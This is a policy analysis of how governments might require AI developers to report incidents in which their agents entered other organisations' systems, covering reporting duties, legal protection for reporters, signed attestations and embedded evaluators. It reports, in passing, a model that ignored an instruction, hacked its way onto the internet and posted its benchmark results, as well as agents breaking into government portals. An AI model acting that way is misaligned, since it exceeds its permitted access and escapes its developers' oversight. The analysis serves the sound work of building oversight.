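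The administration probably did not make incident reporting legally mandatory, although news reports said it had. An executive body needs authority from a law to impose a duty on private companies, and the Force is not a regulator. Its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. On 17 October, eight days after the statement, Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk. This suggests that the statement had not already imposed a binding duty.

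A company might still have been unwise to ignore the demand. The February dispute had shown that the administration could end a developer's government business without any reporting law, and the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator, was examining the safety of AI companies' products. So companies did face a threat, but they had to guess what they were required to report and what would happen if they did not.

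### What followed the demand

By early December the demand had led to voluntary guidance, an offer of leniency and work on a reporting process, but no binding rule. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the Force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way for developers to report incidents to federal officials. NIST and the other two agencies released their voluntary practices the next day. The practices include channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the government, and call for tamper-resistant logs and root-cause analysis. A company that followed them would tell officials far more than California's form requires.

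In November the Force changed its approach. To encourage reporting, officials at a White House meeting urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, possibly longer. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of Bloomberg's reporting, describes this as a shift from the administration's earlier talk of punishing companies under existing law. The officials thought the agencies' standards for regulatory action after an incident might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information.

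This is the most coherent version of the light approach because it directly addresses the legal risk of reporting candidly. But although federal agencies can relax their own enforcement policies, doing so does not bind a state attorney general or stop a victim from suing. The 12 months may also end before anyone goes to court over a report filed in that period.

Michael was still discussing reporting protocols with the companies at that meeting. The Force has 120 days to make its recommendations to the president (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Counted from the Force's creation on 4 October, that period ends on 1 February 2027.

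Congress had not filled the gap either. Delo describes two bills as stalled, one on AI incident reporting and the other on overseeing the development and deployment of advanced models. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the field, several bipartisan proposals would make incident reporting mandatory, and some would add independent audits or ways to shut down a dangerous system, but none had become law by late November.

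Anthropic has drafted a bill and shared it with members of Congress. It would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and outside evaluators to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. It would also override some state laws on incident reporting. A national standard would spare companies from filing under several regimes, but if it defined a major incident as narrowly as California does, it would miss the Medicare intrusion, as would the three laws it replaced.

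### What companies disclosed by choice

OpenAI's disclosure of 20 July is probably the best example in favour of discretion. The company announced that it had taken an unreleased model out of internal use after safety problems, though no victim was threatening to expose it. In one case the model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub (Transformer, *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*). Dean Ball, speaking for the company, said the solution was neither alarmism nor complacency but "careful measurement and monitoring, an engineering mentality, and transparency". Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, which quotes Ball, expresses alarm at the model's behaviour but praises the report's candour.

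Disclosure also spread by example. Nine days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which encouraged other developers to run similar reviews. No legislature could have acted that fast. According to Refresher's *ChatGPT skrývá vlastní chyby. Společnost OpenAI o problému nyní promluvila*, OpenAI introduced a scheme in September to investigate and publish cases of unintended behaviour sooner, even before it has established the cause. If OpenAI had applied that principle to the Medicare case in August, it would have had less reason to spend weeks validating the facts.

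Other disclosures came late. Anthropic missed a batch of transcripts in its July review. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, the company found the batch and a fourth intrusion in it. SecurityWeek reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January. The table shows separately how long each company took to find an event and how long it then took to tell someone outside.

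| Event | From event to discovery | From discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion by an early Claude Opus 4.6, January (Anthropic) | 6 to 8 months | 9 to 39 days, to publication |
| First visa application, May (Anthropic) | 4 to 5 months | About 1 to 2½ weeks |
| Medicare portal, June (OpenAI) | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| False police tip, July (Anthropic) | 72 days | At most 11 days |

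In every case the company took longer to find the event than to report it. Opponents of a strict deadline can cite this, because a deadline would have shortened only the reporting time, which was the smaller part of the delay. Anthropic's notices about the police tip and the visa forms might have met California's 15-day limit without any law requiring them.

But the companies had full discretion over when to search, and several searches began only after outside events prompted them. OpenAI reviewed its old records because of the Hugging Face intrusion, which Hugging Face had detected itself. Anthropic's July review followed OpenAI's disclosure, and the January intrusion surfaced because Anthropic was preparing to open its records to METR. This chain of events began with one organisation's good defences, as Tan would hope. If Hugging Face had been as unobservant as Services Australia, the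 companies might have searched much later.

Outsiders have also found incidents that the companies had not announced. OpenAI itself reported that its agents had interacted in unforeseen ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. But Transluce, an independent research laboratory, recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack on the Education Department's website by agents presumed to be OpenAI's, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. Most of this record concerns the two developers that have published the most. When another developer has disclosed nothing, a government relying on voluntary notice cannot tell whether that developer had no intrusions, never looked for them, or found some and did not report them.

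## The case for a legal duty to report, with protection for those who report

Supporters of a legal duty would require a developer to report once it learns that its agent has entered someone else's system. Many would also limit how authorities can use the report against the company. By early December 2026, Australia's government had promised to legislate the duty and agreed to explore the protection, but had enacted neither.

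### Why the duty would fall on developers

The developer holds the records of what its agents did, so it often knows of an intrusion before the victim does. OpenAI was the only party that knew of the Medicare intrusion for at least 29 days. But a developer that reports an intrusion can expect bad press, questions from ministers and perhaps an investigation, and it will probably avoid all of these by staying silent if the victim has noticed nothing.

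Companies that don't disclose intrusions also gain an advantage over competitors that do. OpenAI and Anthropic have the longest public lists of intrusions partly because they have published the most. A law that required every developer to report would remove much of this advantage.

Former employees told a British parliamentary inquiry about commercial pressures, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can discourage people from raising concerns, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The inquiry's report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), treats mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection as separate gaps in British law.

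Manifold has listed 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12 per cent gave the exact model and version. Manifold sells security for AI systems, and the 70 days include the time companies took to discover the incidents, which a reporting deadline would not shorten. But the list also excludes every incident that companies did not disclose.

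### The developers' own request for a standard

At the Australian hearing on 6 October, Jason Kwon of OpenAI said, "We would support a framework on mandatory disclosures," as quoted by The Straits Times. He said OpenAI's staff were trying to devise a disclosure standard while they were learning about the Medicare breach, and added, "That is a function that a legal measure can provide." David Masters, Anthropic's head of policy for Australia and New Zealand, said his company would also be open to a law.

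Kwon's account of a company without a standard is plausible. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025), part of the non-profit's survey of AI companies, recorded "No information found" for OpenAI's framework on reporting serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed an information-sharing agreement through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. It covered flaws that could compromise AI safety or security, unauthorised access to frontier models, and dangerous capabilities. An agent's break-in at a statistics portal doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, and the companies had agreed to share information with one another, not with the victim's government.

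The two companies had reasons to be agreeable that day. Both were waiting for approval of large Australian data centres where they had agreed to be the main buyers of computing power. Supporting "a framework" also doesn't commit a company to any particular trigger, deadline or penalty. Their evidence supports the claim that a duty is workable more strongly than it supports any specific version of that duty.

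The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations, has proposed a voluntary alternative to a legal duty. Members would share information about incidents with each other and with affected organisations through an exchange. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would be expected to meet time limits, such as 72 hours for notifying customers. The proposal makes it harder for developers to argue that a limit of a few days is impossible to meet, but a developer could avoid the limits by not joining.

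### Australia's plan

Australia was working on rules for AI companies before it knew of the Medicare intrusion. In July 2026, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced national standards for AI in *AI in Australia's interests*. A new Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department would draft them, and legislation would follow in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. By 18 September the government was consulting on a version that might require companies to report "rogue AI" incidents (cmwlsn, 2026, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*). The Prime Minister's office heard about the Medicare intrusion a day later, so the proposal was probably not a response to it.

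The case prompted a rapid review by several government bodies, including the Signals Directorate and Services Australia itself. On 10 November ministers published the review's 18 recommendations, accepted all of them and announced their own plan for legislation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that they have not published the full review, and that Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot check the evidence behind the officials' advice.

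Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* quotes Albanese telling reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting", but their wording is weaker than that. The table follows Piper Alderman's account of the ministers' plan and the text in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), an article on a site that tracks incidents involving agents.

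| Measure | What the officials recommended | What ministers have promised |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting (recommendation 3) | "Consider" mandatory AI safety reporting with time limits, covering misaligned behaviour, agentic cyber incidents and possibly more | To legislate rapid notification of incidents |
| Protection (recommendation 4) | Explore ways to support timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as protections for developers and others who disclose them | Only to do this exploring |
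| Criminal law (recommendation 8) | "Consider" reforms, including penalties for egregious regulatory non-compliance, a failure-to-prevent offence, or both | Only to consider them |

By accepting a recommendation to consider something, a government commits itself only to considering it. The firmer promise on reporting comes from the ministers' own plan, which would put six obligations on every frontier AI company that wishes to operate in Australia:

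- maintain security controls at all stages of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from its models;
- allow independent evaluation of its models;
- notify the Australian government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these obligations with "significant penalties" and draw on the AI Safety Institute for technical expertise. Ministers have not said how large the penalties would be, whether directors could face them, which companies count as frontier developers or what counts as "rapidly". *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reported that the government was still writing the bills. The government appears to have published neither a draft bill nor finished standards by early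 December.

Recommendation 3 is broader than any of the laws now in force. "Misaligned behaviour" usually means a model acting against what its developer or user intended. The recommendation does not require injury, deception or catastrophic risk, so a law that followed it closely would cover the Medicare intrusion and probably the failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare. A literal reading would also cover a chatbot that ignores a formatting instruction, so the drafters will have to narrow the wording. Bot Mutiny reports that Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the June intrusion would have breached the proposed laws.

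The ministers' plan also leaves unclear whether the victim must be told, since it requires notice to the government but does not mention the organisation whose system the agent entered. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* describes a time limit for informing "affected parties", but none of the six obligations requires developers to inform them.

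Australia is combining reports with a search for weaknesses in government systems that agents could exploit. The Home Affairs department has ordered a stocktake of those systems by March 2027, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Tan recommended this kind of defence in Singapore, and a government can pursue it alongside a reporting law.

### How limited-use protection works

Australia already protects some organisations that report cyber incidents. Parliament created this limited-use protection in late 2024, through the Cyber Security Act and an amendment to the law governing the Signals Directorate. Suppose criminals steal files from a hospital group by way of a server that the group had failed to update. The protection would then work as follows:

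1. The group voluntarily tells the Signals Directorate, or the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the government's response to major incidents, about the theft and the missing update.
2. The agency may use the information, or pass it on, only for purposes listed in the law. These include helping the group respond, advising ministers and protecting national security.
3. Agencies may not use the information to investigate or penalise the group for breaking civil or regulatory law, such as the Privacy Act. The law makes an exception for criminal offences.
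4. Prosecutors and regulators generally cannot use the report as evidence against the group in court. There are exceptions, for instance if the group lied in it.
5. The privacy regulator can still open its own investigation, demand the group's maintenance records and seek a penalty on the strength of those records.

The protection covers the report but not the facts described in it. A regulator can still penalize a company for a serious failure that the company reported, but it must prove its case from other evidence.

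The scheme fits AI developers badly because its drafters had victims in mind. The Cyber Security Act protects an "impacted entity", meaning an organisation that the incident affects, which in the Medicare case was Services Australia. OpenAI could argue that the incident affected it indirectly, but a company deciding whether to report would want more certain protection. This is presumably why the officials asked for protections "analogous to" the existing ones instead of relying on those.

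The current protection also mostly covers information that companies volunteer, whereas a reporting law would require developers to provide it. In its final report in late November, the parliamentary committee on AI recommended closing that gap. Under the proposal, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), regulators could not base penalties on information that the law had required a company to give certain authorities about potential unauthorised activity, though they could still investigate independently. Australia already requires businesses to report ransom payments within 72 hours, and the Cyber Security Act puts similar limits on how those reports can be used.

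Ministers have been vaguer than the committee. Their plan of 10 November does not mention limited-use protection. HeadTopics says companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, but gives no source. The promise to explore recommendation 4 is a much weaker commitment than that.

### Whether penalties discourage companies from looking

The main objection to a duty backed by penalties is that it may produce fewer reports. A company can only report what it knows, and it may prefer not to look for intrusions if finding them leads to a fine.

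A developer that cared only about money might not search its old records for intrusions if the fine were the same whether it reported an intrusion itself or someone else exposed it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the fine is $50 million and that a search would cost $1 million and have a 50 per cent chance of finding an intrusion. If the developer doesn't search, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone else exposes any intrusion that took place, so not searching costs 0.5 × 0.1 × $50 million, or $2.5 million on average. Searching and reporting any intrusion it finds costs $1 million + 0.5 × $50 million, or $26 million on average.

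Raising the fine makes this worse. At $500 million, not searching costs $25 million on average and searching costs $251 million. The incentive to search depends on the gap between the penalty for an intrusion the developer reports and the penalty for one that somebody else exposes. With the original $50 million fine for concealment, searching is cheaper if the penalty after a prompt report is below $3 million. Limited-use protection could bring the penalty below that level, but not reliably, because the regulator might prove the case from other evidence.

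The calculation leaves out developers' reasons to search that are unrelated to fines. They want models that stay within their tasks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic searched their records in 2026 without a law requiring it. The calculation also leaves out a developer that searches, finds an intrusion and hides it. Such a developer risks exposure by its own staff, and better protection for whistleblowers would increase that risk. A law could also penalise the failure to search. Australia's proposed duty to maintain security controls at every stage might be broad enough to do this, as might a requirement to sign regular assurances.

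### What aviation's reporting schemes suggest

Airline safety has the longest record of protecting people in exchange for candid reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore brought in NASA, which has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

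The NASA scheme has received well over a million reports, but air traffic grew and filing became easier over the same decades, so the total alone is weak evidence of the effect of protection. Denmark offers a clearer comparison. In 2001 it required air traffic controllers to report safety incidents, made their reports confidential, and protected them from punishment if they reported within 72 hours, with exceptions such as deliberate sabotage. Reports at Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

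Denmark introduced the duty, the confidentiality and the protection together, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the increase in reports. The Danish result therefore supports the combination that Australia is considering more than it supports protection alone. Many of the additional reports probably concerned small events that controllers had not bothered to file before.

This evidence also concerns individuals. An air traffic controller who fears for their job may only need reassurance, whereas an AI developer has lawyers who will weigh the report's legal protection against the lawsuits it might still provoke. A closer comparison is the FAA's separate programme for companies, under which an airline that promptly discloses and repairs a violation can avoid a fine. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 aircraft,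 then kept flying them for about a week with the knowledge of an FAA supervisor. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2008 the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

Southwest disclosed the problem to the regulator, but the flights continued. Protection for AI developers should therefore depend on what they do after reporting, such as stopping the training run, preserving the logs and warning the victim. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a system modeled on American rules for other security-critical industries, in which a government agency would help amend the developer's safety and security procedures after an incident. An order to repair a weakness need not be a penalty, so a government could have this power and still protect developers that report.

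Aviation also suggests separating the body that receives reports from the one that punishes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats who receives reports, how the law enforces reporting and whether reporters stay anonymous as separate choices. It also discusses how schemes run by regulators differ from those run by other agencies. If Australia's new regulator both received the notices and imposed the fines, its staff would find it hard to gather evidence independently of a report, because they would already know exactly which records to demand.

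Anonymity is less useful here than in aviation. NASA can remove a pilot's name and still have a useful account of a near collision. A report on a break-in by a frontier model, even with the developer's name removed, would identify the developer to almost anyone who follows the industry.

Near misses may suit a voluntary channel better than a compulsory one. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends a hybrid framework that includes mandatory reporting. Such a system could require reports of actual intrusions and invite protected reports of failed attempts, which are far more numerous and harder to define. Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a common format for such reports, covering the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. Developers could easily supply most of this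 without admitting fault.

### A failure-to-prevent offence alongside protected reports

Under the failure-to-prevent offence in recommendation 8, a developer would be guilty if its model behaved harmfully and it had not taken reasonable steps to stop the model. Prosecutors would presumably not have to show that anyone intended the intrusion, which they could not prove in the Medicare case. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company commits it if an associate bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, unless the company proves it had adequate procedures to prevent this.

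Supporters believe that fines alone will not deter such wealthy companies. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher quoted in Bot Mutiny, wants the people in charge to be criminally liable because "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". The offence could also encourage monitoring, because a company that had watched its agents closely and fixed earlier faults would have a stronger defence than one that had never looked at its logs.

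But after an intrusion the incentive may reverse, because a candid report could help a prosecutor show that the company had not taken reasonable steps. The existing limited-use protection would help only partly, because it does not stop investigators from using a report to investigate criminal offences. If Parliament created the new offence and copied the old protection, police could use a developer's report to start an investigation, even if prosecutors could not show the report to a court. The developer's lawyers would then advise it to write very little.

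Parliament could avoid this by also protecting companies that report promptly from prosecution for the new offence, unless their conduct was reckless or deliberate. Some careless companies would then escape prosecution. That is easier to accept if severe incidents are unavoidable, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* suggests by applying normal accident theory, the view that complex systems will eventually produce serious accidents. But some of the 2026 intrusions were avoidable. Anthropic's test environments were connected to the internet through a configuration error, and a government might reasonably want to punish a company that kept making such errors.

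The other criminal option, penalties for egregious regulatory non-compliance, would conflict less with protected reporting. It could apply to a company that hid an intrusion, destroyed its logs or repeatedly ignored orders to repair a weakness. A company that reported on time would not face penalties for hiding an intrusion, so staying silent would be riskier than reporting. The officials' wording allows ministers to adopt this option alone or together with the failure-to-prevent offence.

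## The case for signed assurances backed by outside access

A reporting duty covers only the events that a developer has noticed and decided to treat as incidents, however well it protects those who report. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare intrusion, and it did not send the EU a formal report about its agents' activity at RubyGems.

One remedy is to require developers to sign a statement at fixed intervals, covering the whole period since the last one, and to let outsiders test it. Without such a statement, a developer can conceal an intrusion by staying silent, without saying anything false. If it has signed a statement that it searched and found none, concealing an intrusion means lying, which a court can punish.

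Most public demands so far have asked for disclosure or outside access, but not both. American legislators have asked for a full count of intrusions without a way to check it, while parliamentary committees in Australia and Britain have asked for outside access, apparently without a signed statement to check. In September, ten House members from both parties gave a reason that supports asking for both when they wrote that Congress could not rely on risky testing protocols and "self-selected public reporting", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They pointed out that OpenAI had not known for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face.

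### Four statements a developer could sign

Signed assurances differ greatly in what they commit a developer to. Suppose Australia had required one about its government systems for April to June 2026, the quarter of the Medicare intrusion, with a signing deadline of 30 July. The least demanding version would cover only what the company knows:

> As of 30 July 2026, the company knows of no unauthorised intrusion by its agents into any Australian government system between 1 April and 30 June 2026.

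This statement is false only if the company knew of an intrusion when it signed. On the published record, OpenAI could have signed it truthfully, because the earliest known internal record of the Medicare case dates from 12 August or shortly before. A company that never looks at its logs could truthfully sign it every quarter. The wording also has to refer to the company's knowledge rather than the signatory's. If Kwon's account is right, Altman could truthfully have signed a statement as late as 1 September that he personally knew of no intrusion.

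A statement about a search demands more:

> The company searched the transcripts and network logs from all training, evaluation and internal use of its agents from 1 April to 30 June 2026. It compared every outside connection with the attached list of Australian government addresses, and staff read each transcript with a match. They found no unauthorised intrusion.

This statement is false if the company leaves out some of the records, departs from the method, or finds an intrusion and omits it. Anthropic's July review missed a batch of transcripts, so a statement that it had covered everything would have been false even if the signatory believed it. But the statement is still true if a reviewer reads the transcript of an intrusion and fails to recognise it, so its value depends on how good the search is.

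OpenAI's email to Services Australia contained an unsigned statement of this kind. OpenAI offered to provide supporting evidence, but the passage Information Age quoted does not specify which records the review covered or what counted as a credential. A stated method would have made it easier to tell whether the review had missed the credentials that OpenAI later listed.

A developer could also sign a statement about its controls. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it isn't supposed to, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). In a signed form, that might become:

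> From 1 April to 30 June 2026, the company monitored in real time every training or evaluation run in which an agent could reach the internet. Staff could stop any such run immediately. The annex lists all exceptions.

This statement is false if even one unmonitored run is missing from the annex, whether or not the agent did any harm. It would still be true if the monitoring worked as described but staff overlooked a break-in. An outsider can check it by comparing the list of runs with the monitoring records, which is easier than checking that no intrusions occurred. But a developer could sign a false statement in good faith. Anthropic did not know that a configuration error had connected its test environments to the internet, so it could have honestly attested that they were isolated.

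The remaining option concerns the future:

> If the company learns of facts suggesting that one of its agents has entered an Australian government system without permission, it will notify the Australian Signals Directorate within 72 hours, even if it is still investigating.

This is a promise rather than an attestation. A company signs it falsely only if it does not intend to keep the promise. It breaks the promise by giving notice late, as OpenAI would have done in August. The promise adds little where a law already sets a deadline, but a government without such a law could write the promise into a contract.

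A developer's statement that it knows of no unreported intrusions is worth little by itself, because a developer that never looked could truthfully sign it. A government would do better to ask for signed statements about both the developer's search of its logs and its live monitoring controls. If both statements were true, an intrusion could go unreported only if the live monitoring and the log review had both missed it. The developer should also have to correct either statement when it learns of an error, since the next quarter's search may find an intrusion from the previous quarter.

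### What three American precedents suggest

The United States has asked company executives to sign comparable statements about software security, defence contractors' networks and company accounts.

| | Secure software form | Defence contractors' affirmation | Certification of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Chief executive, or an employee who can bind the company | A senior official responsible for compliance | Chief executive and chief financial officer |
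| What they sign | The company follows listed practices for secure development | The company meets the required security controls and will maintain them | The report has no material misstatement to their knowledge, and they have evaluated the company's controls |
| How often | When selling to an agency, with notice if the statement stops being valid | Every year | Every quarter |
| Knowledge needed for liability | Knowing and wilful falsehood | Actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | Knowing falsehood, for criminal penalties |
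| Cost of a false statement | Up to five years in prison | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if wilful |
| Outside check | None as a rule | An assessor every three years, for many contracts | Annual audit |

The software form is the closest in subject and the least encouraging. President Biden ordered stronger rules for federal software in 2021, after hackers broke into government agencies through a compromised SolarWinds product. From 2024, suppliers had to sign a government form attesting to their development practices. In January 2025 Biden ordered CISA to begin checking these attestations and encouraged the National Cyber Director, a White House official, to refer attestations that failed the checks to the Attorney General. Trump cancelled both provisions that June, before the checks began.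 In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement. It criticised the process for putting compliance ahead of real investment in security, and let each agency decide whether to keep using the form.

Critics of signed assurances can cite this as box-ticking, though supporters can answer that the government never ran the part of the scheme that would have caught a false form. There seem to be no published measurements of whether suppliers' software became safer, so the episode cannot settle the argument.

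Defence contracting offers better evidence, because some false statements came to light. In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP gave the Pentagon a score of 104 for its own cybersecurity, on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct it until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed the company. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case, which a whistleblower inside the company had started. The prospect of liability did not make MORSECORP report an accurate score, or correct the false one quickly after the consultant found the error.

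The whistleblower had a financial reason to come forward. Under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the federal government, a person who brings a successful case typically receives between 15 and 30 per cent of the money recovered. The act also helps the Pentagon because it treats deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge, so an executive who signs without looking cannot rely on not having known. That would remove part of the incentive not to search, because a developer that avoided its own logs and then attested to them would be liable for the false attestation. However, the act protects government money. It covers a developer that claims federal payment, but would not help a government that buys nothing from the company whose agent broke in.

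Certification of accounts has the longest record. Congress introduced it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The evidence that it changed conduct is mixed:

- Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) studied the first round of certifications, which the SEC demanded from large companies in the summer of 2002, and found no reaction in share prices. Investors seem to have learned little from the signatures.
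- Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that companies manipulated their profits less through accounting adjustments after the act, but more through real decisions such as cutting research spending to meet a target.
- Weston Smith, the finance chief of the hospital company HealthSouth, testified that he had tried to resign to avoid certifying false accounts. He signed in the end, then went to prosecutors in March 2003. A jury acquitted the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, who had also signed.

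The act also created a new regulator for auditors and raised several penalties, so nobody can attribute the decline in accounting manipulation to the signature alone. The shift to other kinds of manipulation is a warning for AI, because developers who had to attest only to intrusions into government systems might watch those systems closely and neglect everyone else's.

AI developers would benefit from a practice that grew up around the act. Many chief executives ask the managers below them to sign first, each for their own part of the business, so that bad news reaches the top before the deadline. Someone on OpenAI's security team knew about the Medicare intrusion by 12 August, but Altman reportedly still did not know on 1 September. If a signature had been due between those dates, the team's manager would have had to tell Altman or sign a false statement.

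Who bears the penalty matters more than its size. A settlement like MORSECORP's would have little effect on a leading AI developer, but few executives would risk prison by signing a statement they had not checked. Criminal liability should apply only to statements the signer knows are false. Extending it to honest mistakes would encourage lawyers to hedge every sentence until the statement committed the company to nothing.

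### Demands for a full count

Members of the US Congress have come closest to demanding a complete list. On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for logs and other information about their security lapses. Both companies replied, but neither had released its logs, and Casar judged both replies insufficient, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), a press release from his office.

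Casar came close to requesting an attestation when he asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, and whether the company had disclosed those events to any government body, affected party or the public. Casar said Anthropic's reply did not address the question. He asked both companies to respond again by 15 September.

Later that month three Democrats, Josh Gottheimer, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. According to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, they asked the companies to provide, by 2 October, a complete inventory of their models' attempts to access outside systems and a detailed account of the safeguards against future breaches. They cited the Medicare case and unauthorised access to US government websites, and wrote that such events would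 be serious cybercrimes if a human were responsible.

The letter asked for more information than the specimens above would provide. It went to three companies beyond the two that had published the most, so candid answers would have filled an important gap. No company appears to have published a reply by early December. The members could not compel a reply, because only a congressional committee can issue a subpoena. The criminal law on false statements to Congress mainly covers administrative matters and authorised investigations, so it probably would not have applied to a misleading answer to an individual member's letter.

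### Evaluators inside the company

In a letter to Albanese on 12 October, Australia's parliamentary committee on AI recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua. Such experts, known as embedded evaluators, have access to a developer's models, records and staff. Unlike an auditor who visits once a year, an embedded evaluator could learn of an intrusion while the company was still investigating it.

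David Pocock, an independent senator on the committee, complained that an adviser in the Prime Minister's office had vetted the letter's recommendations before the committee sent them. The news agency AAP saw a copy on which the adviser had made suggestions and written "fine" beside some passages, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). The chair and her opposition co-chair insisted that the committee worked independently. The vetting makes the committee's early advice look less independent of the government, but it is weak evidence against the proposal itself, because AAP did not identify any recommendation that had changed as a result.

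The committee had published its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, by 24 November, before its 30 November deadline, as Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* shows. The report recommends that frontier developers actively monitor risks and accept independent evaluation and auditing. The committee envisages embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to a company's systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman. A company that trains its models overseas could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes, so Australia would not need to station its own staff in California.

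"Employee-like" access is a high standard. Some OpenAI employees knew of the Medicare intrusion in August, and an evaluator with the same access could have learned of it then too. The ministers' plan of 10 November promises only independent evaluation of models, and an evaluator who tests a finished model may never see the training logs that record an earlier intrusion.

In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has called for a regulator that could require independent verification of developers' safety claims. The committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to Society for Computers & Law. It would also require a new assessment when a system's capabilities, safeguards or use change materially. If that rule applied to signed assurances, a developer that gave its agents new tools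 could not rely on last quarter's statement about its controls. Burnham wants other countries to adopt four safeguards, including assessment by independent experts.

The two developers with the longest public lists of intrusions have said they will accept embedded evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to this in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In a second essay in November, Amodei proposed testing, auditing and independent evaluators as principles for legislation, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A pledge leaves the company free to choose the evaluator, set the terms and end the arrangement. A law could let evaluators report directly to the government without the company's permission and keep their access after an unwelcome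 finding.

Anthropic's own experience is the best evidence that outside access works. Its staff completed a review by themselves. Preparing material for METR then led them to the transcripts they had missed. We can't tell from one case how often that would happen.

### Statutory audits

Illinois's SB 315 also provides for independent audits of large developers. Whether these would uncover intrusions depends on what the auditors have to examine. An auditor who checks a company against its own safety framework will concentrate on catastrophic risks, because the law requires frameworks to cover those. The auditor could find that the company had fully followed its framework while its agents were breaking into statistics portals. Frameworks are not due in Illinois until 2028, so such an audit would also come too late for incidents in the next year.

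California's Assembly Bill 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and would let members of the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors. This register would help a government avoid auditors with bad records, but it would not require anyone to hire an auditor, and neither does California's SB 53.

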